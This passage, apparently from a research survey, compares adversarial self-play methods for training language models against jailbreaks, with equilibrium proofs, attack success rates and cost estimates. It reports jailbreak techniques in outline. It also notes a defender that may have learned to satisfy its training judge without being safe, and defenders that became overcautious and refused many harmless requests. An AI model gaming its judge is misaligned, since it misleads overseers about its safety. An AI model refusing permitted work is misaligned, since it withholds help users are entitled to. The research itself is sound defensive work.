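The payoff is unreliable too, because the judge is a trained model. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports a blind human audit of 500 answers. When a judge called Granite had counted an answer from one small model as a successful jailbreak, the human reviewers found it harmful only 14 per cent of the time. For a second judge, HarmBench, the figure was 79 per cent. The reviewers also found harm in 3 per cent of the answers that both judges had cleared.

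### The argument that every answer is safe at equilibrium

Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at Nash equilibrium answers every prompt safely. They assume that the defender scores −1 for an unsafe answer and at least 0 for a safe one, including a refusal. Suppose the equilibrium defender answered some prompt $p_0$ unsafely. An attacker could hold the defender's score to −1 by always sending $p_0$, so the equilibrium attacker must hold it at least that low. But the defender could score at least 0 against any attacker by refusing every prompt. It would therefore gain by switching, so it could not have been at equilibrium.

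Wen, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAGIC* that if the defender's answers are random, this guarantees safety only on average. Suppose the defender answers $p_0$ unsafely 10 per cent of the time and scores 0.5 the rest of the time, for an average of 0.35. If another prompt holds the score to 0.2, the attacker never sends $p_0$, so the defender's unsafe answers to it don't lower the defender's score.

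The paper's theorem uses a stricter equilibrium, the subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender's reply must be optimal for every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Let $M(p)$ be the highest score of any answer to $p$. If a refusal scores at least 0, then $M(p) \ge 0$. An optimal defender gives only answers that score $M(p)$, since any other answer would lower its average. Every answer it might give therefore scores at least 0, which counts as safe. The scoring in the experiments fits this definition. The defender gains 1 point for a safe answer and loses 1 for an unsafe one, and it gains or loses 0.5 depending on whether it correctly refused or complied. Its total is therefore positive exactly when the judge labels the answer safe.

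The second proof shows that a defender that maximises the judge's score on every prompt gives only answers the judge considers safe. This result doesn't depend on the attacker's behaviour. A program that refuses everything would be just as safe, so the hard part is staying useful. Liu and colleagues tested one existing defence that almost eliminated harmful answers but cut a Llama model's compliance with harmless requests from 92.4 to 0.4 per cent. In practice, the attacker helps by finding prompts that the defender doesn't yet answer well.

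### Whether the assumptions hold in training

A refusal is a safe answer to almost any prompt, so it is reasonable to assume that a safe answer exists. The argument is less simple when training also rewards usefulness. Liu and colleagues treat their additional reward terms as limits on which policies each player may use, and state that the theorem still applies unchanged. But these limits exclude the always-refusing defender in the proof, because defenders must not refuse harmless requests. They also exclude an attacker that only sends $p_0$, because attackers must remain able to write harmless prompts. The proof can be repaired by applying the argument only to harmful prompts, provided the defender can tell them from harmless ones.

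The first proof also assumes that the attacker can send any prompt. The second doesn't, but it assumes that the defender replies optimally even to prompts it may never have seen. In training, the attacker only rewrites requests from a dataset, and Self-RedTeam penalises it for changing their meaning, so the defender isn't trained directly on prompts this attacker never writes.

Neither study proves that training reaches an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues state that their theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't guarantee convergence to one. Wen and colleagues say that computing an exact equilibrium is generally intractable for large language models. They approximate one by alternating between the two models, starting with the defender, and training each for 15 steps while the other is frozen.

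If the equilibrium claim held for the finished models, no attack would succeed. The MAGIC attacker succeeded on 9 per cent of 600 harmful requests against the MAGIC defender built on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. An attacker without this training did about as well, at 10.5 per cent, so the trained attacker was probably not a best response. Wen and colleagues also ran search attacks, which revise a prompt repeatedly using feedback from the target. The strongest succeeded 54.7 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent before the defender's training. These attacks used a different set of requests, so their rates are not strictly comparable with the MAGIC attacker's, but the gap between 9 and 54.7 per cent is what a weak attacker oracle would produce.

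Attackers did better still when they could make several attempts. Wen and colleagues tried ten attack plans for each harmful request, in conversations of up to three turns. A single plan worked 43 per cent of the time, and at least one of the ten worked for 85.4 per cent of requests. If each plan had independently had a 43 per cent chance of working, at least one would have worked for 99.6 per cent of requests, so the defender resists some requests much more consistently than others.

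### How much safer the models became

Liu and colleagues tested Self-RedTeam on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and it improved all five on most of 14 safety benchmarks. Wen and colleagues trained three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using a method they call AdvGame, which they describe in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, first released in December 2025. All three studies tested Qwen2.5-7B on the adversarial prompts from WildGuardTest, and the table shows how often those prompts drew a harmful answer.

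| Study | Judge | Original model | After Self-RedTeam | After the study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | WildGuard | 30.3% | 17.9% | same |
| Wen and colleagues | Qwen3Guard | 36.5% | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| Paulus and colleagues | GPT-4o | 38.6% | 22.0% | 1.2% |

The three measurements of Self-RedTeam differ by up to 7.6 percentage points, and the choice of judge is one likely reason. The MAGIC study contains a larger discrepancy. On 320 plain harmful requests, without any rewriting, the original model gave harmful answers to 25.0 per cent according to Qwen3Guard and 25.6 per cent according to GPT-4o. After MAGIC training, which used Qwen3Guard as the judge, the rates were 1.9 per cent according to Qwen3Guard and 13.4 per cent according to GPT-4o. The defender may have learned to give answers that Qwen3Guard rates as harmless but that aren't always safe. That can't be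 the whole explanation, because the two judges' rates also differed for Self-RedTeam, at 4.7 and 19.4 per cent, although it had trained with a different judge.

Liu and colleagues give evidence against overfitting in their own study. Safety still improved when they trained with Qwen3Guard and tested with WildGuard, and it also improved on tests scored by other judges.

The studies also compared training against an adapting attacker with training against fixed attacks. On the adversarial prompts of another benchmark, WildJailbreak, self-play reduced a 14-billion-parameter model's rate of harmful answers to 37.2 per cent, compared with 50.5 per cent for fixed attacks. AdvGame reached 8.5 per cent with an adapting attacker and 16.6 per cent with a fixed one. MAGIC did worse with an adapting attacker, at 19.8 per cent, than with a frozen one, at 12.7 per cent. But the defender trained against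 the frozen attacker complied with only 81.2 per cent of the harmless requests on a third benchmark, compared with 94.5 per cent for full MAGIC. Part of the benefit of an adapting attacker may therefore be fewer needless refusals.

Adaptation also kept the attacks varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3 per cent of its attacks used the same tactic. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30 per cent.

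### Rewards that are not zero-sum

Paulus and colleagues argue that safety training is not naturally a zero-sum game. The defender should answer a harmful request with a deflection, meaning safe information on a related subject. If the attacker's objective is simply the opposite of the defender's, it can win easily by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a deflection nor a harmful answer. Such attacks teach the defender little about jailbreaks.

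AdvGame instead rewards the attacker for getting compliance with harmful requests and deflection of harmless ones. These scores for a harmful request, with numbers chosen for illustration, show the difference:

| Defender's answer | Defender | Zero-sum attacker | AdvGame attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deflection | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful compliance | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A zero-sum attacker is indifferent between harmful compliance and gibberish. The AdvGame attacker gains only from compliance.

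AdvGame also uses two separate models and a judge that compares two answers instead of scoring one, so it is hard to tell how much the new payoffs contribute. The version of AdvGame closest to Self-RedTeam keeps the separate models and the new payoffs but has the judge score single answers. It allowed harmful answers to 14.9 per cent of adversarial prompts on HarmBench and 22.3 per cent on WildJailbreak, compared with 16.8 and 41.1 per cent for Self-RedTeam and 4.7 and 8.5 per cent for full AdvGame. Much of the improvement therefore came from the way AdvGame judges and trains the models.

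Dropping the zero-sum condition removes several guarantees. The attacker no longer tries to minimise the defender's payoff, so other attackers may leave the defender with less than it gets at equilibrium. For example, an attacker that wants gibberish, perhaps to put a service out of action, may do more damage than the equilibrium attacker. Different equilibria may give the defender different payoffs, and the defender's strategy from one may not form an equilibrium with the attacker's strategy from another. The double oracle algorithm no longer has upper and lower bounds on the game value, and a linear program no longer solves the restricted game. The first proof of safety also fails, because it relies on the attacker minimising the defender's score.

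The second proof survives, since it requires only that the defender reply optimally to each prompt. AdvGame doesn't quite meet this requirement, because it penalises the defender for moving away from the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy under this penalty is

$$\pi^*(a \mid p) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid p)\, e^{R(p,a)/\beta},$$

where $R$ is the defender's reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The formula gives a positive probability to every answer the original model might have given, including unsafe ones. With $\beta = 0.1$, as in the experiments, and a safe answer that earns 1 more than an unsafe one, the odds of the unsafe answer fall by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. At equilibrium, answers would be almost always safe.

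Paulus and colleagues use this penalty to argue that their game has exactly one equilibrium. In their argument, the defender's answer can depend on the original request and whether it was harmful, but the defender sees only the rewritten prompt. If a harmful and a harmless request could lead to the same prompt, the best answer would depend on how often the attacker produced that prompt from each request. AdvGame limits this problem by rejecting rewrites that change the request's meaning.

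The trained defender was much harder to attack than Self-RedTeam's in most tests. On Qwen2.5-7B, two search attacks that produce readable text succeeded 7.2 and 10.0 per cent of the time, compared with 37.2 and 40.3 per cent against Self-RedTeam. A third attack, which uses the model's weights and produces unreadable text, succeeded 25.3 per cent of the time, slightly more often than against Self-RedTeam. AdvGame is not designed to stop such attacks. The Llama version also became overcautious, and its compliance with harmless WildJailbreak prompts fell from 98.8 to 69.9 per cent.

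Developers could train with AdvGame's payoffs and still test for the worst case by training new attackers to minimize the defender's reward.

### Populations of attackers and defenders

Self-RedTeam, MAGIC and AdvGame each train the current attacker against the current defender. None of them keeps a population or solves for a mixture.

In *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained both attackers and defenders. They named the problem the Red Teaming Game and solved it with PSRO, using PPO to train each new model. The models had 3 billion parameters and ran on eight A100 GPUs. Each game was a conversation of three exchanges that opened with a prompt from a dataset. A trained toxicity model scored every exchange, and the attacker also earned a reward for varied prompts.

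The measured gap fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 over 15 rounds, on a scale where average toxicity scores ranged from roughly −15 to 10. By the end, about 10 per cent of attacks succeeded. The true gap may be larger, because trained oracles can miss the best response.

Another comparison showed the risk of training against only one opponent. A defender trained against a fixed attacker beat that attacker (average toxicity −9.65) but lost to an attacker from the PSRO population (average toxicity 7.43). An attacker trained against a fixed defender also lost to a defender from the population.

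No 2026 paper appears to apply PSRO or double oracle by name to jailbreaks or to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Hennes and colleagues' code-writing version of PSRO uses a language model as the oracle, but for ordinary games. The closest methods keep populations but don't solve for an equilibrium mixture.

Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Pressure*, train four attackers and four defenders with rewards that are not zero-sum. Each policy faces a frozen committee of opponents, and every 50 rounds a tournament replaces the weakest policy with a variation on stronger ones. They designed the method to find security flaws in code, but also used it to train a guard model against jailbreaks. Attack success, as scored by a judge not used in training, fell from 36.0 to 4.6 per cent, compared with 8.9 per cent for an existing guard. *Hardening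 Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution* (2026) also proposes scoring each attacker against the whole population of defenders, so that attackers don't specialise in beating a single defender.

| Study | Policies in training | Zero-sum safety rewards | Solves for a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | One model in both roles | Yes, plus extra terms | No |
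| Wen and colleagues | One attacker, one defender | Yes, plus an extra term | No |
| Paulus and colleagues | One attacker, one defender | No | No |
| Pahwa and colleagues | Four attackers, four defenders | No | No |
| Ma and colleagues | A growing population on each side | Yes | Yes |

### What a full loop would cost

For a table with 20 policies per player and scores between −1 and 1, the sampling bound requires about 7,700 judged conversations per cell, or 3.1 million in total. Suppose the attacker and the defender each write 500 tokens per conversation, and one graphics processor (GPU) generates 10,000 tokens per second by running many conversations at once. The conversations would take about 86 GPU-hours, or roughly 100 including the judge's work.

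Training would probably cost more. A Self-RedTeam run takes two to four hours on four H200 processors, or 8 to 16 GPU-hours. Growing each population from 1 policy to 20 means training 38 new policies. At that rate, training would take about 300 to 600 GPU-hours and the whole loop about 400 to 700, or roughly 1,200 to 2,100 dollars at 3 dollars per GPU-hour. An AdvGame run may use 16 processors for up to 48 hours. If every policy needed that much computing, the loop would take up to 29,000 GPU-hours and cost nearly 90,000 dollars. Larger models would raise both estimates.

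The populations can be stored in little space. Pahwa and colleagues keep one base model and train a small set of additional weights for each policy, about 0.1 per cent of the model's size. For a model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, a policy takes about 14 megabytes instead of 14 gigabytes.

The payoff table might need more precision than this estimate assumes. If a safe answer scores 1 and a harmful one −1, an error of 0.05 in the average score is an error of 2.5 percentage points in the attack success rate, which is too large to distinguish a defender that fails on 1 per cent of prompts from one that fails on 2 per cent. Reducing the error to half a percentage point would take 25 times as many conversations under the same bound, or about 2,500 GPU-hours, though fewer conversations would be enough if attacks rarely succeed. More conversations would not correct the judge's mistakes,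 so the budget should also cover human checks on a sample of its labels.
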